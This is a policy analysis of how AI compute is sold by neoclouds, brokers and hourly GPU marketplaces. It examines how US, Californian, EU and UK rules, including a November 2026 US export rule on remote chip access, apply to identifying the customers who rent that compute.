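CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, reported that it had more than 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of power in use at the end of September 2026, twice as much as at the start of the year, and contracts for more than 4.6 GW in total (CoreWeave, 2026). Its backlog, the revenue it still expects from signed contracts, was about $132.5 billion, up from $66.8 billion at the end of 2025 and $15 billion at the end of 2024. That revenue depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity on time.

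Commitments from OpenAI and Meta, which both train large models, add up to as much as $36.6 billion, about two-thirds of the $55.6 billion backlog that CoreWeave reported for September 2025. The share is approximate because both commitments are maximum figures and CoreWeave may already have received part of the money. CoreWeave also claims nine of the ten leading model developers as customers. That is good evidence of its reach, but it does not show how much of their work these developers do on CoreWeave.

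CoreWeave now depends less on any single customer than its revenue suggests. At the start of 2025 one customer made up 85% of its backlog, and by the end of the year none made up more than 35%. Microsoft's large share of revenue reflects contracts that CoreWeave had already begun to fulfil. An overseer would want both figures, because revenue suggests which customer CoreWeave most needs today and the backlog suggests which labs will depend on its machines over the next several years.

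Anthropic's deals allow a rough comparison between four neoclouds and a hyperscaler, Amazon. The Straits Times reports the sums for the neoclouds. De Andres (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider*, gives the Amazon commitment and the details for Nscale and Lambda.

| Company supplying Anthropic | Reported sum | Power | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Over $100 billion | Up to 5 GW | 10 years |
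| Fluidstack | $50 billion | — | — |
| Nscale | $45 billion | 460 MW | 6 years |
| SpaceX | $45 billion | — | — |
| Lambda | $35 billion | About 350 MW | — |
| TeraWulf (building and power) | About $19 billion | 401 MW | 20 years |

The four newer cloud sellers' deals total $175 billion, well above Amazon's, but Amazon would supply more capacity measured in electricity. Nscale and Lambda together would supply 810 MW, about 14% of the combined total for those two and Amazon. If the Fluidstack and SpaceX deals cost about as much per megawatt as the Nscale deal, they would add nearly 1 GW and raise the newer sellers' share to about 26%.

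Power is a better basis for comparing these contracts than price, because the prices cover different things. Nscale's contract comes to about $16 million per megawatt per year and includes Nvidia's next generation of processors. TeraWulf's comes to about $2.4 million because it covers a building without the chips. The same calculation probably understates Amazon's price, because its 5 GW is a maximum that it will presumably reach over years. It gives about $2 million with computing included, which is less than TeraWulf charges for the building.

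A fair first guess is that between a seventh and a quarter of Anthropic's newly contracted capacity would pass through neoclouds and similar sellers. This estimate could easily be wrong. It leaves out the capacity Anthropic gets from Google, which would lower the share if included, and it assumes that Amazon supplies its maximum, so the share could be higher if Amazon supplies less. It also covers only one lab and, in large part, data centres that are still under construction. Even so, a scheme that covered only the hyperscalers would miss a substantial part of what this lab has ordered.

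Public documents do not provide enough information to work out a reliable figure for the industry. Contracts are reported in dollars or megawatts, seldom in chips, and do not normally reveal how much of the capacity will train models and how much will serve customers. Capacity that a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud can appear in both companies' totals. Financial Express also notes that money from one deal sometimes pays for another.

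For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, including three from hyperscalers, but none was willing or able to say how many GPUs any cloud region had. Their October 2023 census recorded which types of chip six hyperscalers offered in each place. It left out smaller providers and TPUs, so it would have missed most of the deals in this section.

### Renting by the hour

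A GPU marketplace works very differently from a six-year contract for a West Virginia data centre. This account describes how the best-known sites worked in 2025, and they change their terms often. On Vast.ai, the owner of a machine, who may be a data-centre company or a hobbyist with a few graphics cards, installs the site's software and sets an hourly price. The listing shows the chip type, memory, location and a reliability score. When a renter chooses a machine, the software starts a container on it, which is a sealed package that holds the renter's programs. The site charges for the time and takes a cut.

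Runpod listed machines in professional data centres separately from machines owned by individuals. SF Compute dealt in larger clusters and worked more like a commodity exchange, where customers bought blocks of time and could sell back hours they no longer needed. CoreWeave, which is not a marketplace, also offers hourly rental, which it calls pay-as-you-go, alongside its long contracts.

Sign-up is quick because quick access is the main attraction. A renter typically gives an email address and a means of payment and can be using a GPU within minutes. There is no negotiation, and the seller doesn't ask who owns the renter's company, if there is one. A payment card can be traced to a bank that has identified its holder, but the holder may not be the person using the GPU.

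On a site like Vast.ai, the record is also split between the site and the machine's owner. The site has the renter's account details and the times of each rental. The owner has the machine, perhaps in another country, and may know nothing about the renter except that someone is paying. An investigator would need information from both, and the owner may be a private person who keeps no records.

A single rented server provides very little computing power by frontier standards. Heim and colleagues estimate that a server with eight H100 chips would take about 1,850 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Renting many servers from different owners does not easily solve this, because machines in separate buildings lack the fast connections that large training runs need. A renter can, however, cheaply run an existing open model or adapt one with some further training. If a government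 is worried about these uses, a threshold set for frontier training will not help, and checking every renter would burden many students and small companies.

### Where subleasing breaks the record

If a broker rents 1,000 H100s from a neocloud for a year, the neocloud records 8.76 million chip-hours under the broker's name, about 7% of what a run of 10^26 operations would need. The neocloud cannot tell from this whether the broker has one customer or fifty. If one developer rents the same amount from each of ten brokers, each supplied by a different neocloud, it has 68% of the chip-hours needed for the run. That is enough to trigger the 50% warning in Egan and Heim's scheme, but each neocloud's records show only 7%, under a different broker's name. Only the brokers know the developer's name, and each knows only about the tenth of the chip-hours it supplied.

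Computing can still be traced after a resale if the reseller keeps its own records and someone can demand to see them. Microsoft would probably meet both conditions, as would an exchange like SF Compute when customers resell hours through its site. Private resales are harder to trace. A renter on an hourly site can install software that lets other people use the machine, and the site's operator would see only one paying account. The operator's terms may forbid this, but it is unlikely to notice and has no financial reason to check.

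In large contracts, the companies know each other's names and have often spent months negotiating. But different companies own the chips, provide the buildings, run the equipment and use the computing capacity, and a tenant can pass that capacity on after everyone has finished checking. An overseer could trace much of this chain by asking each company for its contract with the next, because few companies are involved and the sums are too large to hide. This would fail on an hourly marketplace, where there may be no further contract to ask for and the only name on file is whatever the renter typed when opening the account.

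## Finding out which laws bind the seller

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required compute sellers in general to identify their customers, and later that year the California legislature passed a bill that would have done the same. The governor vetoed the bill, and the federal rule appears never to have become final. The European laws that do bind sellers concern the security of the service. Export controls are a separate body of US law.

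The two failed texts are still worth reading closely because legislators reuse definitions. California legislators copied the cluster size in their bill almost word for word from a presidential order issued the year before. Details like this determine whether a duty applies to a small seller.

### Executive Order 13984

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to address hacking, and it does not mention AI. Foreign attackers were renting American servers, then moving to other servers and destroying the evidence before investigators could get the records through legal process. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules under which US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would verify their foreign customers' identities.

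The order itself put no duty on cloud companies, but it set the definitions that Commerce had to use. A provider is any "United States person" that offers an IaaS product. The definition of an IaaS product explicitly names bare-metal servers and includes free trials. Identity checks must cover a foreign "lessee or sub-lessee". The order sets no minimum number of staff, customers or chips, although the Secretary may exempt a provider or a type of account.

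### Who counts as a provider in the 2024 proposal

Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) turned the order into draft regulations. They cover any US person that offers IaaS, and they also treat US resellers as providers. A US person can be a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under US law or anyone located in the country.

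The definition excludes foreign subsidiaries of American providers, because commenters had argued that including them would go beyond the president's order. An American neocloud could serve foreign customers through a Norwegian subsidiary that owned machines in Norway, and neither company would have to check those customers. If the subsidiary instead resold capacity on the parent's machines, it would be a foreign reseller and the parent would have to supervise it. A foreign neocloud with a data centre in New Jersey would probably be covered if it sold the capacity through a company incorporated in the United States.

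Landlords also seem to fall outside the definition. It requires the seller to provide processing, storage, networks or similar resources, and a landlord whose tenant brings its own servers provides none of these. One of the proposal's worked examples supports this reading. An American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a building that a third company owns, and the company doing the training has to report it.

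A marketplace is harder to classify. The proposal defines an account as a formal business relationship for providing IaaS, with records of the transactions. A site like Vast.ai, which takes the renter's money and starts the container, seems to have such a relationship. If a site only introduced renters to machine owners, the owner would be the provider. Read literally, the proposal would then require a student in Ohio who rented out two graphics cards to have a written programme for identifying customers and to send the Commerce Department an annual certificate. The Department could have granted an exemption, but the draft contains no automatic one.

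### Whether it was limited to large firms

The Department considered excluding small entities as a class but rejected the idea, reasoning that attackers could use an unregulated small provider to harm the wider network. A small provider therefore still needs a programme, though it can be less elaborate than a large provider's. A small US reseller could adopt its supplier's programme by agreement instead of designing its own.

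The Department had little idea how many small sellers there were, and estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers a core group of providers. The higher one adds all 1,812 companies that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, though the Department conceded that most of them probably sold no IaaS. Neither count has a separate category for neoclouds or GPU marketplaces.

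The cost estimate is just as wide, from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year across all firms. That averages about $10,800 per firm at the low end and $93,500 at the high end. A neocloud that rented out 2,048 H100s for 80% of the time, at an assumed $2 an hour each, would take in about $29 million a year. At the 8% operating margin in McKinsey's model, the higher compliance cost would take about 4% of its profit. For a seller with 16 chips, the same cost would be more than a third of revenue. The proposal was therefore affordable for a typical neocloud in 2024, but perhaps not for the smallest owners on a marketplace.

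### The customer identification programme

The seller would first check whether each customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who substantially controls the customer or holds at least 25% of it. If they all were US persons, the seller would have no further duties for that account unless the customer resold the capacity to a foreigner or took on a foreign owner.

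For foreign customers, the seller would collect:

- the name and address, and the places from which the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with dates and times
- the names of the beneficial owners

The seller would then verify the customer's identity, using documents or other evidence, before opening the account. Its written programme would have to set out when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if verification failed. The seller would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify the programme to the Department every year. A violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater. The Department estimated that an employee would take 20 minutes on average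 to identify a customer, verify their identity and record the information.

Egan and Heim's scheme would require more than the identification programme does. The programme does not require sellers to find out what customers want the machines for or to add up each customer's use, and it barely covers American developers. In the earlier example of a developer that rents from ten brokers, each American broker would have to identify the developer if it was foreign, but none would learn that it also rented from the other nine. If the developer was American, none would have to verify anything.

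### Foreign resellers

The proposal could not directly regulate a reseller abroad, so it would work through the reseller's American supplier. The supplier could sell only to foreign resellers that ran identification programmes to the same standard. The supplier would have to give the Department a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request and certify all of its foreign resellers' programmes each year. If the supplier knew that a reseller had failed to correct a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

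This is a workable way to extend a duty past the first contract, since the supplier can cut off the reseller's capacity, but the duty may not reach much further. Suppose a neocloud in Texas sells to a broker in Singapore, which sells to a second broker in Dubai. The Singapore broker would have to verify the Dubai broker, as it would any foreign customer, but it is less clear that anyone would have to verify the Dubai broker's customers. The proposal's introduction describes a foreign reseller as a company with an account at a US provider, which the Dubai broker doesn't have. The definition in the regulations mentions only an IaaS account, so it might cover the Dubai broker.

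The supplier also has a commercial reason not to look too hard for failures, because it must act when it receives evidence of one, and ending the relationship would mean losing a customer. The annual certificates would give the Department a list of foreign resellers to inspect. The Department had no such list when it wrote the proposal, and it left the number of foreign resellers out of its cost estimate because only the providers knew that number.

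### Reports on large training runs

The second half of the proposal came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. A US provider would have to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. The report would name the customer, describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft, and estimate the number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip.

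A provider would have to report within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would report to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Providers exempt from the identification programme would still have to file these reports.

The draft sets no numerical threshold for a large model. The Department planned to publish technical conditions separately and update them. Until it did, Executive Order 14110 supplied interim ones: a training run of more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak capacity of 10^20 operations a second. The reporting duty covered providers of every size but only training runs this large, so most small sellers would never have had one to report.

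A bare-metal seller could not have avoided the duty simply by staying ignorant of its customers' work. The proposal's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and an investigator may infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A seller that rented 60,000 H100s to a foreign AI developer for three months would find it hard to deny knowledge, but the denial would be much more believable if the customer were a reseller with dozens of clients.

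### Objections and present status

The Department received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021. Most commenters expected the rules to be a burden, and many asked to be allowed to match the checks to the risk. Some predicted that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries, and others predicted that skilled attackers would get past any identity check. Commenters also reported that practices varied among providers, but that providers normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. The Department's summary does not separate small providers' objections from those of large ones.

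The fear of losing customers is probably most serious for small sellers that compete on speed. A 20-minute check would remove much of an hourly marketplace's advantage unless the site automated it. The Department responded to some complaints by dropping the national identification numbers that the 2021 order had listed and asking whether small resellers would find it harder to set up a programme. The comment period on the proposal ended on 29 April 2024.

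Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, removing the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the specific duties concerning foreign resellers. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984, so the Department can still use that order as a basis for requiring identity checks, including checks on foreign sub-lessees. But a proposed rule is not binding, and this one seems never to have been made final, so it does not require an American neocloud to identify a foreign customer.

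### California's SB 1047

The California bill instead defined who it covered by the machines they ran. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the text, its duties fell on anyone who "operates a computing cluster" with network connections of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee gives the same definition.

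An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision, the usual basis for comparing training chips. Reaching the bill's threshold of 10^20 operations a second would therefore take about 101,000 H100s. The largest clusters that most neoclouds were building in 2024 had 2,048, or 2% of that number, so most small sellers were far outside the bill.

However, the bill did not specify a precision. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the required number of chips depends on which peak speed one uses. The table leaves out sparsity, a feature that can double the advertised speeds.

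| Chip and precision | Peak operations per second | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 | About 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | About 51,000 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | About 44,000 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9 × 10^15 | About 11,000 |

This omission would have affected which clusters the bill covered. Heim and colleagues thought 60,000 H100s enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations. That cluster meets the bill's definition if measured at 8-bit speed but falls well short at 16-bit speed. Under the 16-bit reading, its operator could have hosted the kind of training the bill was about without having to ask the customer anything. As chips got faster, the bill would also have covered smaller and smaller clusters without any change to its text.

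The operator of a covered cluster needed written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a "covered model". Until 2027 the term meant mainly a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator had to obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Each time the customer used that much compute again, the operator had to validate the information and repeat the assessment. It also had to keep its records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these "know your customer" requirements.

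The bill went further than the federal proposal in some respects, because it covered American customers as well as foreign ones and required operators to ask about purpose. But it did not require them to identify beneficial owners or a customer's own customers. CoreWeave could have complied by recording that Microsoft was renting the machines to supply cloud services. This part of the bill placed no duty on a reseller that operated no cluster, or on a marketplace whose machines were spread across hundreds of unconnected sites. An operator's first violation carried a fine of up to $50,000, which is small compared with a contract worth billions.

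Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. California's later law on frontier developers has no equivalent of the bill's duties for cluster operators.

### Security duties in the EU and the UK

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, sets cybersecurity duties for companies in important sectors, including cloud computing and data centres. It normally exempts a company that has fewer than 50 staff and either an annual turnover or a balance sheet of €10 million or less. Few neoclouds would be exempt. At $2 an hour and 80% use, about 800 H100s would bring in €10 million a year, and the chips would cost considerably more than that to buy.

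It is less certain whether all bare-metal rental counts as cloud computing. The directive defines a cloud service as remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Hourly rental fits this definition well. A whole cluster that one customer reserves for six years is arguably neither elastic nor shared, though its seller might still be covered as a data-centre operator or a provider of managed services. The directive also covers landlords as data-centre operators, while both American texts leave them out.

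Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 that were late, including the Netherlands, where Nebius has its headquarters. A cloud company from outside the EU that offers services there must appoint a representative in a member state.

The UK has regulated cloud services since 2018 under its own Network and Information Systems Regulations, with a similar exemption for small firms. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to widen these rules, and the bill was still before Parliament in early 2026. It would add data centres that can supply at least 1 megawatt to computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. One megawatt is enough for about 100 servers with eight H100s each. The bill would also cover medium and large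 companies that manage other firms' computer systems.

NIS2 requires a seller to control access to its systems, plan for failures, check the security of its suppliers and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident. These duties protect the service and the people who depend on it, but they don't show a regulator who is renting the chips. A customer that trains a dangerous model has caused no incident, because the service has worked as intended. The duty to examine the supply chain covers the seller's suppliers, not its customers. In the terms of Heim and colleagues, European law makes the seller a securer, while the American proposals would have made it a record keeper and, to a limited extent, a verifier and enforcer.

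NIS2 is a security law, but it does require companies that register internet domain names to collect the holder's name and contact details and to have procedures for verifying them. It doesn't extend this duty to cloud providers, so a neocloud's compliance with NIS2 is no evidence that it knows its customers. By contrast, the 2024 US proposal covers cloud servers and expressly leaves out domain registration.

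### The tests applied to four sellers

The table covers four hypothetical sellers: an American hyperscaler, an American neocloud with a single cluster of 2,048 H100s, a foreign company that resells an American provider's capacity, and an American marketplace that takes payment and starts the rentals itself. Each has at least 50 staff and some customers in the EU and the UK. For the two texts that never took effect, the entries show what would have applied.

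| Law or proposal | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Foreign reseller | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024, identity checks (apparently never final) | Yes, for foreign customers | Yes, for foreign customers | Through its American supplier | Probably, for foreign renters |
| US proposal of 2024, training reports (apparently never final; the order behind them revoked) | Yes | Yes, but its cluster is too small for a reportable run | Reports to its American supplier | Probably, but no rental would be large enough |
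| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, for any cluster above the limit | No | No, unless it operates a large cluster | No |
| EU NIS2 (in force; some national laws late) | Security duties only | Security duties only, with some doubt about long bare-metal contracts | Security duties only, if its service counts as cloud computing | Security duties only, if its service counts as cloud computing |
| UK regulations of 2018 (in force; bill to widen them before Parliament in early 2026) | Security duties only | Security duties only, with the same doubt | Security duties only, on the same condition | Security duties only, on the same condition |

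## Applying the US remote access rule of November 2026

A US export control that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes close to requiring neoclouds to find out who is renting their chips, at least for data centres outside the United States. Neither the European security laws nor what survived of the American proposals requires this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the control as an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". An interim final rule is binding while the agency collects comments on it, and the comment period for this one runs until 19 January 2027.

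The rule regulates chips and affects cloud companies because they hold chips. American export law still applies to an advanced chip after it leaves the United States, and it also applies to chips made abroad with American technology. It therefore covers an Nvidia chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a neocloud installs in Norway. Sending the chip on to another country (a "reexport") or handing it to someone else in the same country (a "transfer (in-country)") may need a licence.

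The location of the machines therefore matters more than the seller's nationality. The remote access rule covers the American-owned Norwegian subsidiary that the 2024 proposal would have left out. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule has no exception for foreign data centres that American-headquartered companies operate.

### What the rule replaced

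The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the controls a year later in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Chinese companies then turned to renting computing power. National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as companies there built data centres and sold computing power to Chinese customers.

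The Biden administration responded with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries and for small orders. It also controlled the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed AI models. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The November 2026 rule formally rescinds most of it and is aimed more narrowly at computing power rented to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

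### When a data centre's supplier needs a licence

The central provision, § 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer a covered item with "knowledge" that it is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for certain companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of a chip's power in US export controls. The requirement depends on several conditions, and a small seller could fall outside any of them.

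The rule covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. De minimis provisions often exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts from US export rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that these provisions do not protect a company that knows about the restricted use, so a European server built around Nvidia chips can still be covered.

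The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close American ally. The restricted customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China (which here includes Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen is a restricted customer even if it has never done business in China.

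"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, the same standard as in the 2024 proposal. BIS can also notify a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence, which makes it hard for the company to argue that it did not know. No licence exceptions are available, and BIS decides applications case by case.

### Counting to 12 million

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, so the measure largely avoids the precision problem in California's SB 1047. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group.

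The chip ratings below come from National Law Review, which worked them out from the manufacturers' published performance.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Largest number within the threshold | Smallest number above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 757 (11,984,824) | 758 (12,000,656) |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 (11,988,000) | 334 (12,024,000) |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 (11,988,000) | 223 (12,042,000) |
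| GB200 rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4 racks (10,368,000) | 5 racks (12,960,000) |
| GB300 rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3 racks (11,664,000) | 4 racks (15,552,000) |

This is a low threshold. It takes 95 servers with eight H100s each to exceed it, and they would draw roughly 1 megawatt. BIS had earlier told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much. A frontier training run would take almost 20 years on 758 H100s, based on Heim and colleagues' estimate of the compute it needs.

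So the rule can affect neoclouds that a frontier-training threshold would exclude. A cluster of 2,048 H100s comes to about 32.4 million TPP. Its owner would need a licence once it rented a little over a third of the cluster to a restricted customer.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long it uses them. Under a literal reading of the rule, a Chinese company would exceed the threshold by renting 758 H100s for an afternoon, which would cost about $6,000 if each chip rented for $2 an hour. At the same price, the company could rent 757 for five years, for about $66 million, and stay below it. BIS may not enforce the rule against afternoon rentals, but a seller that rents chips by the hour needs to know how many each customer has running at any moment.

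Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether an operator must add together the computing power rented by separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. A cautious operator would use the combined figure, since the operator faces the penalty for guessing wrong.

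An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's computing across several sites if those sites are "linked data centers". These are facilities joined by physical or digital networks so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Most large clouds probably work this way at least in part. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping restricted customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

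### Customers behind the customer

The words "to or for" extend the control beyond the data centre's direct customer. BIS explains in its introduction to the rule that the control applies when an unrestricted customer trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to a restricted company. The rule's term "Super Intelligence" (SI) means what most people call artificial intelligence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

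Suppose a Norwegian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a broker in Singapore, which passes them all to a restricted company in Shenzhen. The broker is not restricted, but the data centre is still providing computing for a company that is, so its chip supplier needs a licence if the supplier knows this. The same would apply if the broker were an engineering firm that used the chips to train a model for the Shenzhen company. The rule applies however many contracts link the data centre to the restricted company, although a longer chain makes it easier for the supplier to claim that it did not know.

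Providing models is a much wider category than renting chips. An American AI company could run its model on 5,000 chips in Norway and sell access to thousands of businesses, including a bank in Shanghai. The bank would use a tiny part of the capacity, but the law firms do not explain how to calculate its share in TPP. Operators may need new contract terms that require customers to disclose such sales.

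### How the rule reaches a small seller

For most neoclouds, the supplier is the exporter, and BIS has made it responsible for asking about the neocloud's customers. To show that it lacked knowledge of a restricted use, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers.

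A data centre's refusal or inability to answer is what export lawyers call a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping, it is presumed to have "knowledge" of the restricted use, so it cannot defend itself by saying it never asked.

A Norwegian neocloud with 2,048 H100s might rent by the hour and hold little more than an email address and card details for each customer. If it orders another 500 chips and its server supplier asks who owns its customers, the neocloud will not know. The supplier can then press for better information, apply for a licence or turn down the order. Turning it down is probably cheapest unless the order is large. The neocloud may never hear from BIS, but it will have to start identifying its customers if it wants more chips.

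The smallest sellers have some protection because of their size. A data centre with 500 H100s has about 7.9 million TPP in total, so it could not exceed the threshold even if a Chinese company rented all of them. A supplier could reasonably rely on that unless the centre was about to expand or was linked to others. The same reasoning applies to a private person who rents out a server with eight H100s on a marketplace.

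The rule is harder to apply to the marketplace itself. A site that owns no chips has no chip supplier to question it, and machines that strangers rent out separately do not normally work together as one system. A reseller without chips also has no chip supplier, but the data centre it rents from may have to ask about the reseller's customers to answer its own supplier. How well the rule covers a reseller therefore depends on how thoroughly the data centre asks.

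Even when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must tell the buyer that later use above the threshold will need one, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

A check at the time of sale is still weak supervision for a business that rents out computing by the hour, because its customers may be different people a month later. The check also does nothing to constrain a neocloud that already has all the chips it wants. And because the supplier earns money only if the sale goes through, it has a reason to accept plausible answers to a questionnaire without verifying them.

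### Chips already in place

The rule covers later customers by treating a change of use as a transfer. If a data centre starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, the change needs a licence even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same operator. This is the part of the rule that directly binds neoclouds, because the duty applies to whoever holds the equipment, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

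Under a separate clause, a data centre that was already providing a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies before 19 November 2026 must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. It must have the licence by 17 February 2027, and filing an application by then is not enough. The rest of the rule took effect on publication, although Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that the new requirements begin after 90 days.

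The clause is hard to apply because it does not define a significant volume or make clear which prohibition the licence would lift. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably meant the 12 million threshold. If a Malaysian neocloud had been renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company since 2025, nothing about its use of the chips changed on 19 November, so arguably no transfer has taken place. The stated consequence of carrying on without a licence is that the data centre may "face future export restrictions". That could be a heavier penalty than a fine for a neocloud that expects to buy every new generation of Nvidia chips, but it would matter less to one that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out.

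### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply when a data centre provides computing only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Recommender systems choose which products, posts or videos to show a user, and online shops and social media companies run them on a very large scale. The definition covers tools exclusively designed and used to rank, filter or suggest content, and excludes any system designed or used to generate new content.

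The exception makes sense as policy because the rule isn't aimed at systems that rank shoes, but it is difficult to police without seeing the customer's code. A Chinese video company could rent 3,000 chips to rank clips and use some of the chips at night to train a language model. The seller might notice a change in the pattern of work from its network readings, but the rule relies mainly on what the customer and the exporter report.

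### The older control and BIS's claim about 2023

BIS also announced a new interpretation of one of its controls from 2023. Section 744.23(a)(3) requires a licence to export advanced AI hardware "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Many companies took this to mean hardware that such an entity would receive or own. According to the introduction to the 2026 rule, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the section also covers hardware that the entity buys, directly or indirectly, or for which it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user. BIS defines a primary user as one with more than 50 percent of the data centre's total compute.

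The older control, the 50 percent test, matters most for small data centres with one dominant customer. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one Chinese company, the company has about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold. But it also has 60 percent of the compute, so BIS would treat the hardware as exported for that company. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the same company would reach the new threshold at its 758th chip and meet the 50 percent test only at its 50,001st.

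BIS maintains that the 2023 control has always meant this, and it advises companies that broke the control to disclose violations voluntarily. So a supplier or neocloud could be liable for business it did before anyone had mentioned a 50 percent test.

The lawyers have good reason to doubt this. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009 placed cloud computing services outside the export rules, and BIS confirmed this in 2014. BIS's reason, quoted by WilmerHale, was that the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, and it would hardly have needed the bill if it already had that power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments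 "contestable".

The older opinions contradict BIS only in part, because they concern the service of providing computing power, while § 744.23 concerns the shipment of hardware. If a company shipped servers to Malaysia knowing that a single Chinese firm would use all of them, it plausibly exported them for that firm. The argument is much weaker for a neocloud with twenty customers, one of them a Chinese company using 51 percent of the machines. The 2023 control contains no percentage, so nobody could have worked out from it that 49 percent was lawful and 51 was not.

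### Staying outside the rule

A customer can still obtain far more than 12 million TPP by renting from unrelated sellers. Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 700 H100s from a neocloud in Norway and another 700 from one in Japan. Each provides about 11.1 million TPP, for a total of 22.2 million. The data centres are not linked, so neither seller exceeds the threshold. If each neocloud owns 2,048 H100s, the customer has only 34 percent of either cluster, so the older control does not apply.

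The customer might write software that shares work between the two clusters. That might make them linked data centres, because the definition includes digital links, but neither neocloud would be likely to know. The arrangement is awkward for training one large model, but would work well for running a finished model for customers or training two smaller ones.

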